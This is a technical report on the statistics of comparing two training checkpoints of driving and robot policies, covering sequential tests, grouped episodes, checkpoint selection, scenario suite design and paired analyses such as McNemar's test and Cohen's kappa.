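They also compared two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding robot. The early checkpoint, after 10,000 training steps, succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and the later one, after 80,000 steps, succeeded in 92% of 50. The researchers concluded that the early checkpoint was probably under-trained. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials, so more than half of the trials were unnecessary.

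Smaller differences took far more trials to detect. Two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimated that if those were the true rates, even an ideal test given them in advance would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

STEP reduced the number of trials most in a simulated block-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. With α at 1%, STEP needed 225 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the 329 needed by the next-best sequential method. Those figures come from a single sequence of results. Across 400 new sequences generated with the same success rates, STEP needed an average of 266 trials, 19% fewer than the other method's average of 328.

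### Sequential tests when crashes are rare

None of the 45 simulated pairs resembles a comparison between crash rates of 1.0% and 1.2%. The block-stacking task comes closest, because swapping success and failure gives crash rates of 0% and 3%, but that gap is 15 times as wide. To compare 1.0% and 1.2%, the tester would need a maximum of tens of thousands of trials, which would make STEP's table very large. With 43,000 trials per policy, there are about 1.8 billion possible pairs of crash counts at the last trial alone, although nearly all are extremely unlikely.

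*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called N-SCORE, which needs no such table and also accepts graded outcomes. The tester starts with the number 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the current number by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results (1 for a success, 0 for a crash), and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 based only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the number does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better when the number reaches 20.

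The running number doesn't change when both policies in a pair succeed or both crash. At crash rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, this happens in about 98% of pairs, so even an efficient sequential test needs many episodes. In a simulator, where episodes are easy to run, a few planned looks at the data are a simpler option. With five evenly spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 1.6% at each look keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. For 80% power to distinguish 1.0% from 1.2%, this raises the maximum number of episodes per policy from about 43,000 to about 53,000.

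Early stopping also helps least when the two averages are close. A sequential test for a difference will then usually reach its maximum sample size without a decision, which is not evidence that the rates are equal. STEP's option to accept the null hypothesis doesn't establish equality either, because accepting it means concluding that the new policy is worse. To stop early and claim equivalence, a tester has to build the two one-sided tests into the sequential design.

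### Episodes that share a map or a recording

All these formulas assume that episodes are independent. Episodes on the same map or from the same recorded drive tend to have similar outcomes, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people rate language models, gives the standard correction. If each group contains m observations and the correlation between any two in a group is ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

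Suppose a tester runs 43,000 episodes, 100 on each of 430 maps, and the correlation within a map, ρ, is 0.02. The factor is 2.98, so the test is only as precise as one with about 14,400 independent episodes. However many episodes the tester adds, each map provides the precision of at most 1/ρ, or 50, independent episodes, so 430 maps can never provide that of more than 21,500. Matching 43,000 independent episodes would take more than 860 maps. If both policies drive the same maps, some of this shared variation cancels out of the difference in their crash rates, and paired tests use this to gain precision.

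The correction can be much larger than this. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that adjust the actions of an existing robot policy. One of them raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points over 1,800 pairs of episodes, but the episodes came from only 18 tasks. The 95% interval, which allows for variation between tasks, was 10.2 to 43.8 points, or about 34 points wide. Treating all 1,800 pairs as independent would have made it about 6 points wide. The narrow interval would be reasonable for a claim about those 18 tasks, but not about tasks in general. Similarly, the towel-folding trials used five starting positions ten times each, so they are better evidence about those five positions than about others.

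A tester can allow for grouping without estimating ρ by resampling whole groups. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 video frames from 150 driving scenes. The researchers drew 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, kept every frame from each, and recalculated the result. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Rerunning the same scenario also creates groups, because the runs differ only by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error triples, the test needs nine times as many observations to be as precise as it first seemed.

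### Choosing among many checkpoints

A training run may produce dozens of checkpoints, and developers often keep the one with the lowest measured crash rate. That low rate is partly due to luck, so it tends to be below the checkpoint's true rate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error when choosing among K candidates, (1 − h²)σκ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured results, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

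If 20 checkpoints all have a true crash rate of 1% and each is tested for 1,000 episodes, any differences between their measured rates are due to chance, so h² is zero. With σ at 0.31 percentage points and κ at 1.87 for 20 candidates, the formula gives an expected lowest measured rate of about 0.4%. Crash counts this small are skewed, and an exact calculation gives nearly 0.5%. A tester who compared the checkpoint with the lowest rate to an ordinary one on those same episodes could mistake luck for the benefit of longer training.

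Selection can also make two crash rates look equal when they aren't. A tester who searches the early checkpoints for the one whose measured crash rate is closest to the final policy's may pick one that looks closer than it is by chance. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing the checkpoints using one set of episodes and comparing them on a new set.

Comparing every checkpoint with every other raises the chance of a false alarm, because ten checkpoints make 45 pairs and each comparison can produce one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among the 45 comparisons, leaving about 0.11% for each. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1.0% from 1.2% in any one of them then takes about 92,000 episodes per policy instead of 43,000. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed by running more of them on pairs that are hard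 to separate and by passing the error allowance of settled comparisons to those still open. In its experiments, this took up to 50% fewer trials than existing methods with the same guarantee. A tester who chooses one early and one late checkpoint in advance makes only one comparison and needs no correction.

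## Building a scenario suite that can separate policies

In the worked example, a tester who draws scenarios at their normal frequencies needs about 1,000 episodes to see one pedestrian step out. With a scenario suite, the tester decides how often each situation occurs, so testing a rare situation takes no more episodes than testing a common one. But the suite's overall crash rate no longer reflects the crash rate in normal driving. The comparison also depends on which classes the tester picks, how many scenarios there are and how hard they are, what controls the other cars, and whether the developers have already seen the suite.

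### Which scenario classes to include

An early checkpoint has had the least practice in situations that are rare in training, so a tester can start by counting how often each kind of situation occurs in the training data. The tester can also take scenarios from existing suites such as InterPlan, which *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of recorded scenes modified to include rare situations. Its eight classes are construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, stopped vehicles to edge around, overtaking with oncoming traffic, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic.

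Ordinary manoeuvres can separate policies too. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 269 turns at junctions from three simulators. Two models that both score 0.46 on the own test of one simulator, HUGSIM, passed 51% and 68% of the turns from that simulator. The HUGSIM score barely reflects this difference because only 10–16% of failed episodes end at a turn. The 95% intervals for the two pass rates overlap (34–67% and 51–83%), so the difference is not yet a firm result, but it is a reason to test more turns.

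The suite also needs routine driving, since a policy can do better in dangerous situations but worse in ordinary ones. *SafeBench* (Xu, 2022) found this kind of trade-off among driving agents.

Within a class, the tester can calculate scenarios that are hard but fair. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, do this for merges, making sure that a safe course of action exists so that a crash counts against the policy. The tested car starts at exactly its braking distance from the merge, so it can still stop and wait. It can also go first, provided that the car approaching on the main road has room to brake. If that car drives at the speed limit v, the tested car takes time t to clear the merge, and B(v) is the braking distance from speed v, the smallest safe distance is

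x = vt + B(v)

Li and colleagues place the approaching car 72 metres away, which is the distance travelled at 14 metres per second in the 4 seconds needed to clear the merge, plus 16 metres for braking. They apply the same reasoning to a stationary car beyond the merge. Waiting and going are then both safe in theory, but going leaves no margin for error.

Control scenarios help explain a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has 100 pairs of short routes, each pair at one location with the same traffic. One route contains a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Some unfamiliar routes contain a harmless object, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, that the policy should drive past. In the worked example, a tester could rerun every pedestrian scenario without the pedestrian. A checkpoint that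 crashes both times has trouble with the road itself, and one that stops both times is cautious in general rather than responding to the pedestrian.

### Scoring difficulty with a classifier

Most scenarios in a class may be too easy to show a difference. Suppose another driver contests only a fifth of the dense merges in the worked example, and neither policy crashes in the rest. If the under-trained policy crashes in 50% of contested merges and the well-trained one in 25%, their crash probabilities across all merges are still 10% and 5%. By the formula in the previous section, telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 scenarios per policy, while telling 50% from 25% takes about 55. A score that identified the contested merges would therefore reduce the number of scenarios needed to about an eighth.

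In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google obtained such a score from a classifier. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners, the software that chooses the car's path, would have a collision or near miss in a given ten-second scene. Its training set was about 5,600 scenes that people had labelled positive and 80,000 that they had labelled negative. The researchers ran it on 4 million other scenes and made test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

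They then compared four training methods. Behaviour cloning and MGAIL both imitate human drivers, but MGAIL practises in a simulator. SAC is reinforcement learning, and BC-SAC combines it with behaviour cloning. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. These are the failure rates after training on the hardest 10% of the training scenes, averaged over three random seeds:

| Test set | Behaviour cloning | MGAIL | SAC | BC-SAC |
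|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 5.79% | 4.21% | 4.33% | 2.59% |
| Hardest 10% | 3.45% | 2.57% | 4.11% | 2.01% |
| Hardest 50% | 2.71% | 2.20% | 3.66% | 1.76% |
| Unselected scenes | 3.64% | 2.45% | 5.60% | 2.81% |

BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of scenes. It failed slightly more often on the unselected scenes, but that difference is about as large as the variation between seeds. The unselected scenes come from a different collection, which is probably why some methods failed more often there than on the hardest 50%.

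The traffic may explain part of the reversal. Other road users replayed their recorded movements, and BC-SAC covered only 88% of the human drivers' distance, compared with 97% for MGAIL. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures for each policy from the hard scenes. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a recorded vehicle hit a car that had departed from the recording. Caution could hurt BC-SAC more in easy scenes, where there are fewer other crashes for it to prevent.

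A classifier of this kind finds scenes that are hard for the planner behind its labels, but another policy may have different weaknesses. The same problem arises with Test14-Hard, the set of nuPlan scenarios that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed (PDM for short) handled worst. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) object that this builds one planner's weaknesses into the test. When comparing an early checkpoint with a late one, the worst choice would be to select scenarios in which the early one crashed, because some of those crashes were bad luck and the selection leaves out scenarios where only the late one crashes.

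### Scoring difficulty with a formula

Distelzweig and colleagues score scenes with a formula instead. It uses what happened in the recording, so no planner's failures affect the selection. For each scene they measure six quantities, divide each by a threshold, cap the result at 1 and add up the weighted results:

| Quantity | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the driver's path | 0.30 | 4 |
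| Time steps with less than 3 seconds to a collision | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration, counted more when others are near | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering, counted more when others are near | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal, in metres | 0.10 | 100 |

The total is halved if the driver can reach the goal without turning or changing lanes. The time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if they kept their current speed and direction. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second.

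An invented merge has three crossing paths, 30 time steps close to a collision, half the threshold for acceleration and the full threshold for the other three quantities. It scores 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.75. In a second scene, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car going straight on. This scene has one crossing path, 15 time steps close to a collision, hard braking, no steering, four road users nearby and a goal 100 metres away. Its total is 0.415, which is halved to about 0.21. A suite of the highest-scoring scenes would be full of merges and might contain no pedestrians, even though the policies in the worked example differ most in the pedestrian scene.

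The formula takes less work to build than the classifier, which needed tens of thousands of human labels, but it relies on hand-chosen weights. With either method, the tester should set the classes beforehand and use the score only to choose scenarios within each class.

### BehaviorBench and a reversed ranking

The formula is part of BehaviorBench, a suite that Distelzweig and colleagues built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Its interactive set contains the 1,000 scenes with the highest scores, and its random set contains 1,000 scenes drawn without regard to difficulty. One car in each scene is under test, and a traffic model controls the other vehicles. The suite offers eight kinds of traffic:

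- replayed recordings
- the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car ahead
- SMART, a model that learned from recordings to predict how traffic moves
- a self-play policy trained with PPO
- aggressive, normal and cautious versions of another self-play policy, which takes the weights of its reward as an input
- a mixture of those three versions

Each episode gets a score between 0 and 1. The score is zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it is 0.2 times a comfort score, plus 0.5 times the share of time the car points along its lane, plus 0.3 times a score for staying near the centre of the lane. The published results are averages of these scores, multiplied by 100.

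The two sets rank planners differently. Against replayed human traffic, PDM beats the self-play policy on the random set and loses to it on the interactive set:

| | Random set, PDM | Random set, self-play | Interactive set, PDM | Interactive set, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 56.87 | 53.43 | 20.68 | 37.07 |
| Reached the goal | 60.1% | 82.0% | 21.2% | 63.7% |
| Caused a collision | 4.1% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

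The self-play policy's composite scores are averages over three training runs. The percentages below them seem to come from a single run, since the paper lists them beside slightly different composite scores.

Only the composite ranking reverses between the random and interactive sets. PDM causes fewer collisions on both, and its advantage is much larger on the interactive set. Its collision rate is slightly lower there than on the random set, probably because it so often makes little progress. PDM cannot change lanes, but it drives neatly, earning about 95 points for each random scene in which it reaches the goal, compared with about 66 for the self-play policy. The composite ranking therefore depends on neat driving in the random set and on reaching the goal in the interactive set. A tester who wants to know about crashes should compare collision rates in each class and report progress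 separately.

### Suites that are too easy or too hard

A suite is saturated when good policies all score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that this has happened to Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The planner PDM proposes 15 paths that follow the lane at different speeds, checks them for collisions and other faults, and picks the best. It scores 92.13 out of 100, so a planner can do well on Val14 with little ability to negotiate with other drivers.

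The results that Wu and colleagues collected in July 2026 support this. Six planners, including PDM and two self-play policies, score between 92 and 94.2 on Val14. SPDM, a version of PDM, scores 92.28 on Val14 when it considers 15 candidate paths at each step and 91.60 when it considers 60. On InterPlan, the same two settings score 42.00 and 63.66. The settings are almost tied on Val14, and the one that scores slightly higher there does much worse in rare situations.

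A suite on which policies score high can still separate some of them. Val14, for example, could expose an early checkpoint that drives badly on ordinary roads. But it is a poor choice for comparing two checkpoints with similar average crash rates, because most of its scenarios are the kind that dominate the average.

Scenarios that every policy fails also don't help separate policies. In one Fail2Drive class, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best learned models fell from almost perfect scores without the wall to zero with it. The class shows a weakness the models share, but it can't be used to rank them. A tester can drop such scenarios from the comparison or make them easier until at least one policy sometimes succeeds.

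### How many scenarios per class

In the worked example, the crash probabilities in dense merges are 10% and 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the tester needs

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05²

or about 430 merges per policy. The expected result is 43 crashes for the under-trained policy and about 22 for the well-trained one.

With the pedestrian, the crash probabilities are 40% and 4%, and the same formula gives about 17 scenarios per policy. This approximation is unreliable when the expected number of crashes is below one, as it is here for the well-trained policy. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the crashes between the policies, would detect the difference about 66% of the time with 17 scenarios per policy, and would need 22 to detect it 80% of the time.

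The suite therefore needs about 450 episodes per policy for these two classes, whereas comparing the averages took 1.2 million. If the tester will accept a difference in either class as evidence, splitting the 5% false-alarm allowance between the two classes raises the number of merges needed to about 520.

Many published suites have too few scenarios of each type to compare policies within a type. Bench2Drive, a test in the CARLA simulator, has 220 routes, which *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) divides into 44 scenario types with five routes each. With one run per route, a difference within a type is significant under Fisher's test only if one policy succeeds on at least four more of the five routes than the other. Smaller gaps are weak evidence, and with 44 types, a few large gaps will appear by chance.

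The calculation also assumes 430 different merges, not repeated runs of a few. Varying the starting position slightly is still useful, because a single start can give a misleading result. Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts, and most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of turns. But the eight outcomes are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, eight starts of one turn would provide less information than two independent turns, by the correction for grouped episodes given earlier.

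### Choosing the traffic

Most planning tests use one of two traffic models. The nuPlan simulator, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes it, offers replayed recordings and the IDM. The IDM sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and its gap s to the car ahead:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

The car accelerates at up to its maximum rate a until it approaches its preferred speed v₀, and it brakes when the gap falls below the desired gap s\*. The exponent δ controls how sharply its acceleration drops near v₀. Because IDM cars respond only to the car ahead, they stay in their lanes and never negotiate with other cars over a merge.

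Changing the traffic can change which planner looks better. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM cars with a model trained to imitate recorded traffic. They report that the new traffic shows the advantages of learned planners in complex scenes more clearly. BehaviorBench's ranking reversal also depends on the traffic. It occurs when the other cars are replayed from recordings or controlled by the IDM, SMART or the PPO policy, but in the aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed traffic, the self-play policy beats PDM on both sets.

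Self-play policies are especially sensitive to what controls the other traffic. On BehaviorBench's interactive set, the PPO policy caused a collision in 0.5% of episodes when copies of a PPO policy controlled the traffic, 4.0% with IDM cars and 21.2% with replayed recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy has adapted too closely to the traffic it trained with. The gap also appears at checkpoints throughout training. The replay figure probably overstates the danger, since real drivers would have yielded in some of those episodes, but IDM cars do react, and the collision rate with them was still eight times the rate with PPO traffic.

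Both checkpoints should face the same traffic. If each drives among copies of itself, the traffic changes along with the policy, and the tester can't tell which caused a difference in crashes. Testing with at least two traffic models, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a learned one, shows whether the difference depends on how the other cars behave.

Pedestrians need separate treatment because both nuPlan and BehaviorBench replay their recorded movements. A recorded pedestrian steps out at a fixed moment, so a policy that drives slightly slower may arrive after the pedestrian has crossed. To give both policies the same problem, the tester can make the pedestrian step out when the car is a set time away, such as two seconds.

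### What to keep hidden from developers

Developers who can see a suite may train on it, or keep whichever version of a policy scores best on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that tests in CARLA often reuse training scenarios, so a good score can reflect memory. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower on their unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85% to 58% and TransFuser++ from 78.5% to 61.1%, reversing their order. A rule-based driver with full information about the scene succeeded on 95% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them were drivable. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or new objects, but the routes are public, so developers have to be trusted to comply.

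Indirect exposure may matter too. In the turning tests of Gao and colleagues, five models had a "home" simulator, where their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two simulators. Some had never trained on the home scenes, but their developers may have used scores there to choose between versions. The simulators also differ in other ways, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

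A stronger arrangement keeps the scenarios private. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a driving competition in which teams submit their policies and the organisers run them on thousands of unpublished scenes. Each team gets the same fixed number of official submissions, which limits how much it can learn from its scores. Teams can use smaller public sets for development.

When comparing two checkpoints from one run, the main danger is that the test suite overlaps with the training data. The late checkpoint has practised any shared scenario more often than the early one, so the gap between their scores would overstate how much they differ in new situations. A tester can publish the list of scenario classes and a few examples of each, but should take the test scenarios from maps and recordings never used in training.

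### Checking the suite on known checkpoints

Before comparing the two policies, the tester should check that the suite separates checkpoints known to differ and does not separate two runs of the same checkpoint.

For the second check, the tester runs one checkpoint through the suite twice with different random seeds and compares the results as if they came from two policies. At the 5% level, no more than about one comparison in 20 should show a difference. A sound test would produce six or more false alarms in 40 independent comparisons only about 1% of the time. If that happens, something other than the policy has changed between runs, or the episodes within a run are not independent, perhaps because they all share one random seed for the traffic.

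The checkpoints known to differ should come from another training run, so that the tester doesn't tune the suite to the policies being compared. They should also differ in roughly the way the tester suspects those policies do, since almost any suite can separate a finished policy from one that can barely steer. A better pair would have similar average crash rates, but a large earlier test would have shown that one handles merges better. If the suite doesn't show that difference, it needs more merges or harder ones.

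In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use the ratio of signal to noise to measure how well a test separates language models. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints in one training run, divided by their average. The researchers used tests to rank small models trained on different data, then checked whether large models trained on the same data ranked in the same order. The ratio predicted this agreement well (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

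Removing noisy parts of a test sometimes helped more than adding questions. Heineman and colleagues found that some subsets with fewer than half of a test's questions had a better ratio than the full test. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of the Olmo language model applied the method using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and ten models from elsewhere. They dropped some tests, especially yes-or-no tests on which models switched between favouring one answer and the other. For other tests, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full set.

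A driving tester can calculate the same ratio for each scenario class. Part of the noise comes from chance in the episodes. With 430 merges and a true crash rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point even if the policy never changes. If the measured rate varies by much more than that across the last few checkpoints, the policy's skill at merging is unstable late in training, and the tester should compare several neighbouring checkpoints from each stage instead of one.

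### From class results back to an average

A policy's raw crash rate on the suite depends mostly on the mix of scenarios. If the suite contains 1,000 routine scenarios, 430 merges and 22 with the pedestrian, the policies in the worked example would crash in about 4.2% and 2.2% of scenarios, although their averages in normal driving are 1.03% and 0.99%. To estimate the average for normal driving, the tester weights each class's measured crash rate p by its normal frequency f, using the sum given earlier.

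A class in which the tester ran m scenarios contributes f²p(1 − p)/m to the variance of the reweighted average. For the under-trained policy, the standard error of that average is 0.30 percentage points, nearly all of it from routine driving. This is far too large to compare the averages. Even with the most efficient division of episodes between the classes, the tester would need only about 8% fewer episodes than with random sampling, so the suite cannot replace the large test of average crash rates in the previous section.

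The suite is much better at measuring how much the rare classes affect the average crash rate. In the worked example, merges and pedestrian scenarios together add 0.086 percentage points to the under-trained policy's average crash rate relative to the well-trained one's. With 430 merges and 22 pedestrian scenarios per policy, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about 0.04 percentage points.

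The frequencies must match the scenarios the tester ran. If the suite contains only contested merges, they should count as 0.2% of normal driving, not 1%, and uncontested merges need a separate estimate. Errors in the frequencies affect the average but not the comparison within a class. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester believes, their true contribution to the average is twice the tester's estimate.

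## Comparing the two policies scenario by scenario

If both policies drive the same scenarios, the tester can also check whether they crashed in the same ones, which separate crash totals don't show. Two policies that each crash in 20 of 1,000 scenarios may have 15 of those scenarios in common or only two.

### Four outcomes per scenario

In a paired design, both policies drive every scenario with the same starting positions, traffic model and random seeds. Each scenario then ends in one of four ways: both policies crash, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

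*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, a paper by researchers at Amazon, uses this design to compare two rules for dodging other aircraft. The rules are hand-written, but the method works equally well for learned policies. The direct rule steers the drone away from the other aircraft's predicted position at closest approach. The plane rule accounts for cameras measuring direction well but distance badly. It steers at right angles to the plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel, because errors in distance mostly shift the predicted position within that plane.

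The researchers simulated 10,000 encounters, running each one without a manoeuvre and under every rule. For most aircraft, a collision meant coming within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically.

| Compared with no manoeuvre | Direct rule | Plane rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a collision | 947 | 955 |
| Caused a collision | 48 | 9 |
| Collision either way | 33 | 25 |
| No collision either way | 8,972 | 9,011 |

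Without a manoeuvre, 980 encounters ended in a collision. Both columns add up to that number (947 + 33 and 955 + 25), as they should if the two rules faced identical encounters. The rules prevented almost the same number of collisions, but the direct rule caused 48 new ones and the plane rule only 9. Most of the gap between their totals of 81 and 34 collisions therefore comes from manoeuvres that turned a safe encounter into a collision, which the totals alone don't show.

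The researchers also compared the two rules encounter by encounter. Both rules led to collisions in 25 encounters, only the direct rule in 56, only the plane rule in 9, and neither in 9,910. The plane rule was therefore better overall, but not in every encounter.

The ranking of the two rules depends on how much room the drone has. In this test it could move up to 30 metres in any direction across its path. When the researchers cut the vertical limit to 15 metres, the ranking reversed: the direct rule had 8.8% as many collisions as there were with no manoeuvre, and the plane rule had 12.7%. The plane rule usually climbs or descends, so the tighter limit restricted it more.

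### Matching the random numbers

Pairing helps because some scenarios are hard for both policies, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single outcome under each policy, C is the covariance between the two outcomes, and n is the number of scenarios, the variance of the measured difference in crash rates is

(V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / n

Distinguishing a 10% crash rate from a 5% one in dense merges took about 430 merges per policy without pairing. If the under-trained policy also crashes in every merge where the well-trained one does, about 160 merges, each run with both policies, are enough.

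*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that pairing doesn't make the comparison more precise if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and makes it less precise if they are negatively correlated. In driving, a negative correlation could arise when a pedestrian steps out at a fixed moment, because a fast policy may already have passed on the runs where a slow one hits the pedestrian.

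Giving both runs the same seed is often not enough to give them the same random events. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and each random event in the simulation takes the next one. If the early checkpoint brakes, the car behind might make a random lane-change decision that doesn't occur in the other run. That decision uses an extra number, so every later event gets a different number from its counterpart. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. Each policy's average remains valid, but the runs are no longer properly paired.

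Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "car 12, lane change, step 40". An event that occurs in both runs then gets the same number, whatever happened before it. A tester can check for the problem by adding a random draw whose result is never used. If any outcome changes, the numbers depend on the order of events.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired outcomes is McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where exactly one policy crashed. Let b be the number where only the first crashed and c the number where only the second did. If the policies have the same average crash rate, each of these scenarios is equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is

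p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

with a maximum of 1. When b + c is 25 or more, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses an approximation instead. It compares (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact version is easy to compute at any size. It needs at least six such scenarios to reach the 5% level, because even a split of five to zero gives p = 0.06.

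For the drone's 56 and 9 encounters, p is about 2 in a billion. The plane rule also did significantly better against helicopters (27 and 5), fixed-wing aircraft (11 and 1) and ultralights (18 and 3) taken separately.

A scenario in which both policies crash adds one to each total, so b − c is the difference between the two totals. McNemar's test is therefore a more precise test of whether the averages differ. If two policies crash equally often but in different scenarios, b equals c and the p-value is 1, however large b and c are.

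Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, report an exact tie of this kind. They changed one number in a robot policy so that its gripper closed more readily, then ran the old and new versions from the same 240 starting points across seven tasks. Each version succeeded 117 times. Their outcomes differed in 74 episodes, and each version succeeded in 37 of those. McNemar's test can't show whether these differences reflect different strengths or only chance.

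### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures whether two policies crash in the same scenarios more often than chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to the errors of people and neural networks classifying images. With p_obs as the share of scenarios in which the policies have the same outcome, and p_exp as the share expected if their crashes were unrelated,

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

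A value of 1 means the policies crash in exactly the same scenarios, and 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated policies would.

Suppose each policy crashes in 20 of 1,000 scenarios. If the two policies crash independently, their expected agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and nearly all of it comes from scenarios where neither crashes.

| Crashes in common | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Agreement | κ | McNemar's p |
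|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 962 | 0.964 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 975 | 0.990 | 0.74 | 1 |

The raw agreement is above 96% in both cases, so it barely separates them, and McNemar's test doesn't separate them at all.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of copied outcomes when the two policies' average crash rates are equal. If the second policy copies the first one's outcome in some share of scenarios and otherwise crashes at random at the same overall rate, κ equals that share. With equal averages, κ is also the correlation between the two policies' outcomes, so a κ of 0.74 means that pairing the results by scenario cuts the variance of the measured difference by 74%.

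The estimate of κ is imprecise when crashes are rare. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by resampling the scenarios with replacement and recalculating κ each time. For 15 shared crashes, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.9. Two shared crashes could be chance, since unrelated policies would share at least two about 6% of the time. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and a success rate of about 75%, no higher than 90%, so a suite of hard scenarios is better for measuring κ than a sample of normal driving.

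Unequal average crash rates also limit how high κ can be. The two drone rules have a κ of 0.43, and the maximum possible was 0.59 because the direct rule had 81 collisions and the plane rule only 34. If one policy never crashes, κ is zero however often the other crashes.

### How often a policy agrees with itself

A low κ can result from luck as well as from different weaknesses. If crashes depend largely on luck, a policy will also crash in different scenarios when it drives the same suite again. The tester therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is the amount of disagreement between two runs of the same policy.

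In robotics, rerunning an unchanged policy often changes many of its outcomes. When Abbas and Seraj did this with the same simulator seeds, about a third of the paired outcomes changed. After the gripper edit, 74 of 240 outcomes (31%) changed, which is no more than in those reruns. The number of successes on each task also changed by at most one, so there is no sign that the edit changed the policy's strengths. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found similar variation with a real robot arm, where retesting a checkpoint on the same 120 object placements changed 40 outcomes.

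Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, show how this noise can exaggerate an effect. They tested a program that briefly takes over when a robot arm seems to be stuck. On a hammering task, 63.5% of the episodes that had failed without the program succeeded with it. But 43.2% of those failed episodes succeeded when the researchers ran the original policy again, so the program accounts for about 20 percentage points.

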